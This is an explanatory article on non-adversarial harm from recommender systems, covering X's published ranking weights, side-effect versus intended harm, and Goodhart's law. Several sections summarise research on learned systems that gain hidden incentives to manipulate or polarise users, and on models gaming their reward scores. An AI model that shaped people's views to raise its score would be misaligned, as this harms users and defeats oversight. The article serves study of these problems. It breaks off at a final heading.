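# Non-Adversarial Harm from Recommendation Systems

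## How does a recommender system choose what to show?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as the next song on Spotify, the products listed beneath the one a shopper has opened on Amazon, or the next video on TikTok. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a typed request. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trace today's systems to the 1990s. They use news as an example of why people find recommendations useful, since nobody can search for an event they haven't heard of.

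Before a recommender system can pick "good" items, someone has to define "good" as a number. This number is called the objective, and engineers train or tune the system to make it as large as possible. The objective depends on the business. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) reviewed 228 papers from industry and sorted the systems in them into two families. Shops and booking sites mostly want transactions, so they count purchases or the total value of goods sold. Video, music and news services want people to keep watching, listening or reading, so they count clicks and time spent.

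Nearly all of these counts measure engagement, meaning measurable use of a service, such as clicks, plays, viewing time, likes and purchases. Engagement usually serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something valued but hard to measure. Minutes watched might stand in for enjoyment, or for the chance that a subscriber renews next year. A proxy can improve when the thing it stands for does not, so even a shop that cares only about sales has to choose its proxy carefully. Zou and Sun explain that a shop that maximises clicks may fill the page with attractive goods that people cannot afford. If it maximises the share of visitors who buy, cheap goods do well and total sales may suffer. Shops therefore tend to track several such numbers at once.

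### The steps from catalogue to screen

A large service may hold millions of items and has a fraction of a second to choose among them. Running an elaborate model on every item at every visit would take far too long, so engineers split the work into stages, with quick, rough methods first and slow, careful ones last. The details vary between companies, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. The system gathers candidates. Fast methods cut the catalogue down to perhaps a few thousand items that have some chance of suiting this person.
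2. A model predicts, for each candidate, how likely the person is to react in each of several ways: click, like, buy, watch to the end, hide.
3. A formula combines those predictions into one score per item.
4. The system sorts the items by score, then adjusts the order, for instance to avoid showing ten near-identical items in a row.
5. The service records what the person does with the result.
6. Engineers retrain the model on the new records, by hand or on an automatic schedule, and the next visit starts from the updated version.

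Because the sixth step leads back to the first, past recommendations help to shape later ones.

### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering is the oldest source of predictions and still a central one. It recommends items based on patterns in many people's behaviour, without needing information about the items themselves. Stray and colleagues summarise it as "people who liked this also liked that". The example below uses five invented shoppers and six products, where a 1 marks a purchase.

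| Shopper | Tent | Sleeping bag | Camp stove | Novel | Reading lamp | Lantern (listed today) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Ben | 1 | | 1 | | | |
| Chloe | | | | 1 | 1 | |
| Dev | 1 | | | 1 | | |
| Eve | 1 | 1 | | | | |

The stove is clearly the best suggestion for Eve. Of the three other people who bought the tent, two also bought the stove, one bought the novel, and none bought the lamp. Ana, the only other buyer of the sleeping bag, bought the stove too. The calculation uses no information about camping, so the answer would be the same if the columns were labelled with serial numbers instead of product names.

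The last column shows the method's weakness. The lantern would suit Eve very well, but nobody has bought it yet, so no purchase pattern can lead the system to recommend it. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. Zou and Sun note that new products can stay underexposed for long periods when a system relies heavily on past purchases.

Real tables have millions of rows and columns, and simple counting works poorly because almost all the cells are empty. Modern systems instead learn a list of numbers for each person and another for each item. To score a pair, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts the lists so that scores are high for pairs where the person clicked on or bought the item, and low for other pairs. The system can quickly find the items that score highest for a given person, so the technique is well suited to gathering candidates.

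### The scoring formula

Predictions alone do not settle an order, because different items do well on different reactions. One post may attract likes and another replies. The usual solution is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability that this person will take a certain action on this item. Each w is a fixed weight that sets how much that action counts. Unwelcome actions, such as hiding a post, get negative weights.

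Suppose three posts are candidates for the top spot in one person's feed, and the model has predicted three reactions to each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Post | Like | Reply | Share | Score, weights 1, 1, 1 | Score, weights 1, 10, 2 | Score, weights 1, 2, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.32** | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Political argument | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 | **1.08** | 0.46 |
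| Bicycle repair guide | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.30 | **1.12** |

With equal weights, the cat comes first. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the political argument comes first, with a score of 0.06 + (10 × 0.10) + (2 × 0.01) = 1.08. If shares are weighted heavily, the repair guide comes first. The person, the posts and the model's predictions are the same in all three cases, and only the weights differ.

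### The ranking code that X has published

Most companies keep their weights secret, but X, formerly Twitter, published part of its ranking code in 2023 and has released new versions several times in 2026. The fullest version came out on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian account of the release, reports that it included the working weights of the "For You" feed, filtering code, and the code that trains the ranking model. The release made the published codebase roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot quotes.

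The feed follows the sequence above quite closely. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts that the person follows. Others, chiefly Phoenix, search for posts from everyone else. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk through the code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. For each of them the Phoenix ranking model makes about sixty predictions, which the system multiplies by their weights and adds up. These are some of the August weights:

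| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

With the weights for likes, replies and copied links, the invented posts would score 0.40 for the cat, 0.73 for the argument and 1.10 for the repair guide.

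The weights in the table multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post. The formula does not count likes and reports the post has already received. Soon after the release, people began to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X's developers added a note to the code on 14 August to correct this. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. Antipov gives the average probability of a report as more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, and at that ratio the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. The report term can still matter a good deal for an individual viewer. If the model put the chance of a report on the political argument at 0.2%, the post would lose 0.47 points and drop below the cat.

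The system then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow keep 75%. To reduce the cold-start problem, the system can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about the fifteenth or sixteenth place. It also spreads out similar posts. The system then selects 50 posts and shows 35, using the extras to replace any that the safety filters remove at the end.

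The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, an analysis of the 2023 release, pointed out that platforms often change these weights, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since publishing it. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets that year, if one takes a file in the release at face value. In August 2026, a reply counted as much as five. More changes may follow. In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, outlined work on better predictions of how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. When IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) appeared, X had not explained the rollout or how much the new predictions would count relative to the existing ones.

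### Where language models come in

X's code also shows one way recommender systems use language-model technology. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that the January 2026 release introduced a ranking model built on the transformer, the neural network design behind chatbots, and that X's engineers ported the transformer from the language model Grok-1. While a chatbot uses its transformer to predict the next word in a sequence, X uses one to predict a person's reaction to a new post, based on their history of likes, replies and other actions.

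The ranker in the May 2026 version used identifiers for posts, authors and users and did not process the text, so it was an elaborate form of collaborative filtering. Grok was also used in a separate process that examined and judged the content of posts.

The change makes published code less informative. A reader can check a written rule or a short list of weights, but a trained model stores what it has learned about which posts draw replies in a large set of numbers that nobody wrote. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI raised a related concern in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. It doubted that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, because Grok's role in ordering the feed remained uncertain.

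### How companies test a change

Suppose an engineer proposes to double the weight on replies. The company cannot fully tell from past records whether this is an improvement, because they show how people reacted to the old feed. Companies therefore run a randomised experiment, or A/B test. They randomly assign each user to the current system or the changed one, then compare a chosen metric between the two groups after some days or weeks. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ only in the recommender, so a difference in the metric that is too large to be luck must come from the change. If the metric rises, the company usually keeps the change.

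Industry treats this as the decisive test. Zou and Sun call it a necessary part of applied work, and their survey excludes papers that relied only on stored data.

The effects that companies look for are often tiny, but Zou and Sun observe that even a 1% improvement can be worth a great deal at this scale. Having so many users also makes small effects detectable. Suppose people watch an average of 50 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and a new version adds half a minute. With a thousand people in each group, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 1.8 minutes, which would hide the gain. With a million in each group, chance would typically shift it by only about 0.06 minutes, so the gain would be clear.

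If the designers of an A/B test compare viewing time, they learn about viewing time only over the length of the test. They learn about other outcomes only if they chose to record them.

### Who decides what

People at the company choose the objective, the actions to predict, the weights, the data that the model receives and the metric that decides a test. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, explained one such decision. Staff had noticed that the system lacked data on mutual follows (pairs of users who follow each other), so friends were appearing less in people's replies. Bier said this had made the reply section feel "more like a battleground", according to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026). The August code contains a boost of this general kind, which raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for an original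 post by a mutual follow. Because the boost applies to the predicted reply, a friend's post gains almost nothing if the model expects the viewer to ignore it.

The model learns how to reach the objective. Engineers at X give copied links a weight of 20, and training finds whatever patterns in past behaviour best predict who will copy which link. The engineers may not know what those patterns are, and none of them decides that a certain cyclist should see a certain repair guide.

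Users then train the system with every tap, mostly without meaning to, and one person's actions affect what others are shown. On X, for example, a user's report mainly changes what the system recommends to people who behave similarly. Creators study the weights, or guess at them where a company keeps them secret, and adapt what they make. Within about a week of the August release, the trade publication Social Media Today was advising brands to reach more people on X by making posts that users would share by copying the link.

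## What makes a harm a side effect rather than a goal?

Because usually nobody at a company decides what a particular person will see, a recommendation can hurt someone although nobody wished it.

A harm is a non-adversarial side effect when it results from pursuing another objective, such as viewing time or sales, and is not anyone's goal. For example, a feed might keep a student awake until three in the morning because long sessions raise viewing time, even though nobody at the company wanted the student to lose sleep. Harm is adversarial when a person or organisation aims at it or causes it by deliberately abusing the system, as when someone floods a former partner's feed with threatening videos.

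An agent's goals can be hard to identify from outside. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test: an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, supposing that action were certain to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if doing so were certain to bring him the money, so he intends to get the money. He would still prefer the fire if leaving the garage alone were certain to destroy Alice's car, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he foresees it.

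In the student's case, too, the company intends the viewing time and not the tiredness. It would be content with a calmer feed that was certain to bring in as much viewing time. Being certain that a calmer feed would leave the student just as tired would give the company no new reason to switch.

The test also covers means, so a harm is a side effect only if it is neither the end that someone pursues nor a means to that end. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans and run the espresso machine, and Ward and colleagues count both steps as intended because the robot would skip either one if it were going to happen anyway. Similarly, if a recommender's staff notice that people who check the app compulsively watch more, and set out to make checking compulsive, they intend the compulsion even if their only final goal is advertising revenue.

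### Four cases

A seller buys thousands of fake accounts to click on a lamp and review it, and the lamp climbs the rankings. The recommender works as designed, but its data are false. This harm is adversarial because the seller abuses the system to get the result, even if the seller believes the lamp is decent and wishes shoppers well. A brand that makes posts worth sharing because X's weights favour copied links is only adapting to the system, since it fakes nothing. If it paid for accounts to copy its links, that would be adversarial too.

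Some subscriptions take one click to start but a long search through menus to cancel. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) call this deceptive design and note that people generally craft it by hand to exploit cognitive biases. The harm is adversarial because the company uses customers' confusion as a means of collecting fees. This kind of harm can occur without a recommender.

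Suppose a seller pays a shop to move a kettle from twelfth place to second in its listings. If the shop labels the kettle as an advertisement and a shopper ends up with a worse kettle than they might have had, the harm is a side effect of selling advertising. If the shop hides the payment so that shoppers will mistake the position for an honest recommendation, the harm is adversarial because the shop is using a false belief to make sales. If a fraudster buys a labelled boost for a kettle that doesn't exist, the fraudster causes adversarial harm through the shop, even though the shop wanted only the fee.

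A feed tuned only for viewing time is the standard case of side-effect harm, and Ward and colleagues give a small model of it. Each day, a person is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and the system can infer which. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The person will watch the addictive item on any day, but will watch comedy or drama only if it matches that day's preference. The system scores 1 if the person watches and 0 otherwise.

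Matching the person's preference scores 1 every time, and so does showing the addictive item. The objective does not favor either policy because the score leaves out the harm to the person. If the addictive item did not tempt the person, matching would still score 1, but showing the addictive item would score 0. This is a simple example of the problem behind Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

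### What the company expected

None of this settles whether the company saw the harm coming. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, make expectation central to their classification of harms that AI can do to whole societies. They arrange it as a decision tree:

1. Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected".
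3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is "willful indifference".
5. Are the creators mainly state actors? If not, the type is criminal weaponisation, and if so, state weaponisation.

The makers of a recommender for a very large service should expect it to have a major impact, so the third and fourth questions usually matter most.

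Critch and Russell illustrate "worse than expected" with a fictional email assistant. It suggests replies, explains privately why each would be wise, and improves whenever a user sends a suggestion. Users send more of the suggestions when the explanations make them nervous, for instance by warning that a friend might take offence. Over several years, the assistant makes a large part of the population anxious and secretive. Its makers had measured how much people used it, and later wished they had also asked how people felt about their email.

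In the story for "willful indifference", a company's automated A/B testing system finds that the service grows faster when users create problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off any change because the strategy is profitable. One of them arranges an outside audit. The auditors cannot understand the testing system and find no fault, and the company carries on.

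Both stories are invented, so they are not evidence of how often such harm occurs, but they show that the software can be nearly the same in both cases. A recommender could pass from "worse than expected" to "willful indifference" without any change to its code, once people with the power to act have good evidence of harm. Critch and Russell describe "willful indifference" harm as a "side effect of a primary goal like profit or influence". Side-effect harm therefore includes harm that a company knows about.

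Other researchers distinguish harms mainly by whether they were expected. For *The AI Risk Repository*, a database based at MIT, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They coded a risk as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it is unexpected. If a company knows its feed makes people lose sleep and continues anyway, the harm would therefore count as intentional, even if nobody there wants it.

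| The company's position | Adversarial or side effect | Type in the decision tree | Code in the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not foresee the harm | Side effect | Worse than expected | Unintentional |
| It foresees the harm and continues | Side effect | Willful indifference | Intentional |
| It wants the harm | Adversarial | Criminal or state weaponisation | Intentional |

In Slattery and colleagues' repository, 35% of the coded risks are intentional, 35% are unintentional, and the sources are unclear about the rest. These shares describe the risks listed in frameworks, and the researchers did not try to measure how likely or severe each risk is. They also have not tested whether outside coders would assign the same labels.

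The word "intentional" has no settled meaning in this field. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, reserve it for ill intent on the part of a system's builder or user. They compare systems built to do harm with weapons, and general-purpose systems with hammers, which people can misuse deliberately or carelessly. On their usage, the feed that cuts into users' sleep would probably count as unintentional. Figures on "intentional" AI harm may not be comparable, because their sources may define the word differently.

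### Accident, misuse and structure

An older, simpler scheme divides AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, people use a system unethically, most clearly when they are malicious. In an accident, the system behaves in ways nobody intended, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. A feed that raises viewing time, as its makers built it to do, fits neither category very well, because nobody has to be malicious and the system works as intended.

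Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue for a further category, structural risk, which arises from the way a technology shapes people's incentives and surroundings. Their example is Europe's railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced states into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and so helped to cause and widen the war even though the trains ran as planned. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

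They identify a structural risk by imagining one agent behaving differently. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have greatly reduced the risk, the problem lies largely with that agent. If the risk would hardly have changed, it makes more sense to look at the situation everyone is in. They compare this to asking why a slope became so steep, rather than what set off the avalanche.

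Many harms have more than one kind of cause. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars.

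Competition could work similarly on feeds. Suppose one video service makes its feed less absorbing late at night. If its users move to a rival, they sleep no better and the first service loses revenue. How far this holds depends on how easily people switch, and a service that dominates its market could probably do a lot of good alone. Still, competition is a reason to expect side-effect harm even from companies whose staff would rather avoid it.

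### Influence that nobody planned

The harms discussed so far come from what the system shows. A recommender might also change the person, for instance by making them angrier or more dependent on it. Carroll and colleagues ask when such influence counts as manipulation if no designer intended it, and they find four considerations, or axes, in earlier definitions.

The first axis is incentive. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward or reduce its error in training. The second is intent, which here means that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. Intent in this sense is not a claim about a machine's mind or moral status, and designers remain responsible for safety. The third is covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The fourth is harm,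 which on one definition means that the person would have been better off, on balance, without the action.

Each axis is hard to apply. A system may have an incentive to behave in a certain way but never do so, because it lacks the data or the capacity to discover the behaviour. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in software. For covertness, it is unclear how much users have to know before a system's influence stops being covert. Most users realise that something selects their videos, but far fewer could say what it is maximising. Assessing harm means judging which changes are bad and comparing them with some alternative, such as a feed in date order, a competitor's feed or no feed at all.

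Leaving harm out of the definition of manipulation is also difficult. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it harms anyone. Carroll and colleagues point out that this definition would include a system that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn more, since its whole purpose is to change what pupils believe.

Side-effect harm is the wider idea. Suppose a feed shows cooking videos that feature a lot of wine to someone who has recently stopped drinking, because people with similar histories liked them. The videos may do real damage even if the system has no incentive to change the viewer.

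### Incentives without a planner

A system can have an incentive to influence people even if nobody intended to give it one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts with a recommender whose engineers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The engineers only had in mind that it would score better by getting better at prediction, but its score also rises if its users become easier to predict, or if the less predictable ones leave.

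Whether a system learns the unwanted route depends on how it is trained. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program guesses two random numbers each round. Each number averages zero, so the best guess is zero for both unless the program exploits a loophole. Guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly zero in the next round, and so easy to predict.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing without the loophole then produces an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. A program that keeps using the loophole has an error of about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 on one number and 0 on the other, for a total of 1.25. A short-sighted learner adjusts only to the error in the current round, so it responds to the extra 0.25 but not to the later reduction, and it keeps guessing zero. The incentive to use the loophole exists, but Krueger and colleagues would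 call it hidden from the learner.

The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Learners that used the loophole did better over the longer interval, so the outer loop copied them. This could lead to high rates of loophole use, even though the researchers had not changed the measure of success. In a simulated news service, the outer loop also produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. The researchers had built the simulated users to change in response to what they saw, so the experiment shows that selection can speed up such change, not that real readers respond this way.

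A system that plans ahead can learn to change its users' views without an outer loop. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning*, used an algorithm that learns which actions bring the most reward over a series of steps. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new views then succeeded more often.

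Real companies have outer loops of their own, since they retrain models, adjust settings and keep whichever version wins an A/B test. Carroll and colleagues warn that this process might lead to long-term manipulation even when each model predicts only short-term reactions. For example, engineers might compare two models for eight weeks. Both predict the next click equally well, but one happens to recommend more serial videos that bring people back every night. That model produces more viewing time, so the company keeps it and starts the next round of tests from there.

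Whether a recommendation system has an incentive to form habits depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Taken alone, the model predicts clicks, and any habits that result are incidental. The company as a whole, including its tests, selects for habits, whether or not anyone there has noticed. A market in which services compete for attention may select for companies that do this well. The boundary matters in practice because making the model more short-sighted will not help much if the company's tests still reward habit formation.

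### Harm from well-meant instructions

Side-effect harm can come from sources other than the pursuit of engagement. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Pinterest researchers, examines what happens when companies add generative models, which produce text or images, to recommenders. It uses the term "endogenous harms" for damage that originates within the system. Such damage requires no attacker and sometimes results from an effort to prevent harm.

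Their main example is "sanitization". They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a photograph that included used syringes and asked it to write a caption and "use a positive, uplifting tone where possible". The model wrote a cheerful appeal to keep communities clean and green, and left out the syringes. Without the instruction about tone, it described a cluttered outdoor area with bottles, syringes and trash.

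A bad caption can matter because other parts of a recommender may rely on captions to decide what an image contains. If a harmful image has a cheerful caption, a filter that reads only the text will miss it, and the image becomes more likely to reach users. Herlihy and colleagues worry that the same could happen with images that promote self-harm or disordered eating. They suggest checking the caption together with the original image.

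Another safeguard made recommendations worse for the people it was meant to protect. Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o to expand the search "outfits for women 50+" but told it not to mention users' sensitive attributes. It proposed searches such as "best fashion trends for professional settings", which ignore the age the user had deliberately included. These single examples show that a company can cause harm as a side effect of pursuing safety, but the researchers do not estimate how often such failures occur or how many users they affect.

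### Does "side effect" excuse the company?

The most serious objection to the distinction is that it understates companies' responsibility. Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that calling an AI catastrophe an accident absolves developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. Calling it misuse wrongly suggests villains, he argues, when most of the people involved are just somewhat selfish and willing to accept some risk for a large personal benefit. The same objection applies to recommenders. If managers read a study showing that their feed keeps teenagers awake and leave the feed unchanged, calling the harm a side effect makes their decision sound like an accident.

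Several researchers who replied to Krueger thought this put too much weight on a word. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts their eyes for a dare and "accidentally" drives into a shop. Krueger answered that "A known side-effect is not an accident", and asked whether "intend" meant that people sought an outcome or only that they could predict it.

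A harm is a side effect if the company was not trying to cause it, whether or not the company foresaw it. Harms can therefore be unforeseen, foreseen but unintended, or intended, and the company's blame differs in each case.

A company is sometimes, but not always, blameless for a harm it did not foresee. If it measures only viewing time, it will not discover that users are losing sleep, and it may deserve blame for failing to look. A company that foresees a harm and continues anyway cannot plead ignorance. It must justify that choice given how bad the harm is, how many people it affects and what prevention would cost. Intended harm is usually the worst of the three, but a foreseen harm to millions can easily be worse than an intended harm to one person.

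Philosophers have long debated how much the difference between foreseen and intended harm matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Even for people who accept this principle, a harm is not permissible just because it is a side effect. Lawyers also use the term indirect intent, which Ward and colleagues explain as covering the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Courts are now considering what particular companies knew and when.

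Knowing whether a harm is a side effect or a goal helps in choosing a remedy. A service can fight fake accounts by finding and removing them. When the harm comes from the recommendation system's objective, there is no such account to remove, so the service has to change the objective, the weights, the data or the tests.

Some cases are still hard to classify. Suppose a company learns that many teenagers watch at two in the morning and decides to keep that viewing time. It would be just as pleased if they watched for as long in the afternoon and slept well, so the lost sleep is a side effect by Ward and colleagues' test. But watching at two in the morning is nearly the same thing as not sleeping then, and one may doubt whether anyone can choose the first without the second. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The case is clearer if the company finds that distressed teenagers watch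 longer and then selects videos because they cause distress. The distress is no longer a side effect, because the company is using it to increase viewing time.

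## Why does maximising engagement differ from giving people what they want?

People often watch longest what serves them best, which is why engagement became the usual proxy. If they always did, a company that maximised viewing time would do little harm. But a recommender searches millions of items for the highest scores, and an item can score highly either because it is good or because the score overstates how good it is. The harder the system searches, the more these overestimates matter.

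### Score and value

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the problem with a very simple model:

M = G + ξ

M is the measured score, such as predicted minutes of viewing. G, the goal, is the item's true value to the person. ξ (xi) is the error, or whatever makes the score differ from the value. A misleading thumbnail adds a positive error, while a slow documentary that people abandon halfway but remember for years might have a negative one.

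Suppose a video's score is the sum of its value and an error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If a video scores 3, its expected value is 1.5, because value and error have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average. In general, the expected value is the score multiplied by the share of the variance in scores that comes from value, which here is 1/(1 + 1). If the error had a variance of 4, the expected value would be 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

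Among the very top scorers, score and value become almost uncorrelated, but expected value keeps rising with the score, so a video that scores 6 is still better on average than one that scores 3. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this the benign case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

Huge errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution, but they may be more common in engagement. Suppose a service has a million videos, and one in every thousand gets 10 extra points for a reason unrelated to its value, perhaps because it starts a pointless quarrel. Without those bonuses, the thousand top-scoring videos would have an average value of about 2.4. With them, nearly all of the top thousand are quarrel videos, and their average value is about 0, the same as if the videos had been picked at random.

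El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case where true value lies between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of an extreme error falls only slowly as its size increases. As selection by score becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected items first rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would be with no selection.

Score and value can become negatively correlated among the items a service selects. Suppose each item's score is its value plus an error, the probability density of the errors falls with the fourth power of their size, and the service shows only items scoring at least 10. A worthless item needs an error of at least 10 to qualify, and errors that large average 15. An item worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and those average 13.5, so the qualifying items worth 1 have an average score of 14.5, lower than the worthless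 items' average of 15.

With errors like these, a proxy must track value extremely closely before strict selection is safe. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule, if score and value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half of items may be counterproductive. A feed that shows 35 of 3,500 candidate posts selects the top 1%, which by the same rule would require a correlation of about 0.99995 to be safe.

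The result depends on whether value or error has the heavier tail. If a few items are enormously valuable and errors are comparatively modest, the top scorers are excellent. If the largest errors belong to the least valuable items, the result can be worse than when errors are independent of value. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which raising the score then drives value towards its minimum. The mathematics shows what could go wrong with a feed but doesn't establish how often it does, and they call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

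El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already watched. The measure used to choose between versions of the system underestimated this effect. Measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions, but the version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986. The best version available would have reached 56,539. They do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real services because it is so simple.

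### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting on the proxy also selects for error. This is why the video that scores 3 is worth only 1.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

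In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works over the usual range and fails outside it. Someone who watches forty minutes of videos a day probably enjoys them more than someone who watches ten, but a person who watches nine hours a day may not enjoy them even more. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as the system optimises harder.

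Causal Goodhart arises when a proxy correlates with a goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how language models exploit imperfect scores, gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers take more words, but padding an answer does not improve it. Similarly, people tend to finish videos they like, but a service that favours ten-second clips will raise the share of videos that people finish without making anyone like them more.

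Adversarial Goodhart needs an opponent, such as the lamp seller with thousands of fake accounts. The opponent can also be the software. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies the adversarial label to a trained system that actively manipulates its own score. The experimenters thought their models were too weak to do this. The other three kinds of Goodhart can happen on a service where every user is honest and every engineer means well.

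### Two selves, one user

So far, G has stood for "what the person wants" as if that were a single thing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2022) drops this assumption and models a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self keeps watching whenever the next item is tempting. The reflective self decides whether to open the service, and whether to keep watching when the next item isn't tempting.

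The company in this model wants to maximise the user's benefit, but it can observe only behaviour, so it treats longer use as a sign of greater benefit.

In a simplified example, Maya opens a video service to see a friend's clip. On reflection, she values the clip at 5 points and the other videos at nothing. Every video, including the clip, takes time she values at 1 point. After each video, there is a fixed chance, p, that the next one tempts her. If it does, she watches it; otherwise, she leaves. On average, she watches 1/(1 − p) videos.

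| Feed | Videos watched | Value | Cost in time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| p = 0.75 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| p = 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Four clips worth 5 each, no tempting videos | 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Making the feed more tempting doubles Maya's viewing from two videos to four but cuts her benefit from 3 to 1. Giving her three more clips that she values also doubles her viewing and raises her benefit to 16. A company that counts only videos watched sees the same improvement in both cases.

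At p = 0.9 Maya would be better off staying away. If her reflective self foresees this, she stops opening the service and her viewing drops to zero. In their fuller model, Kleinberg and colleagues also find that changes to a platform can raise engagement steadily until users suddenly go "cold turkey". A short A/B test could easily end before users leave, and so record only the rise in engagement.

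Some evidence suggests that people's choices of entertainment do split in this way. *Highbrow films gather dust*, a study of online DVD rentals cited by Kleinberg and colleagues, found that customers kept worthy films longer than light ones before returning them. This suggests that they wanted to be people who watched documentaries, but didn't want to watch one that evening.

### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

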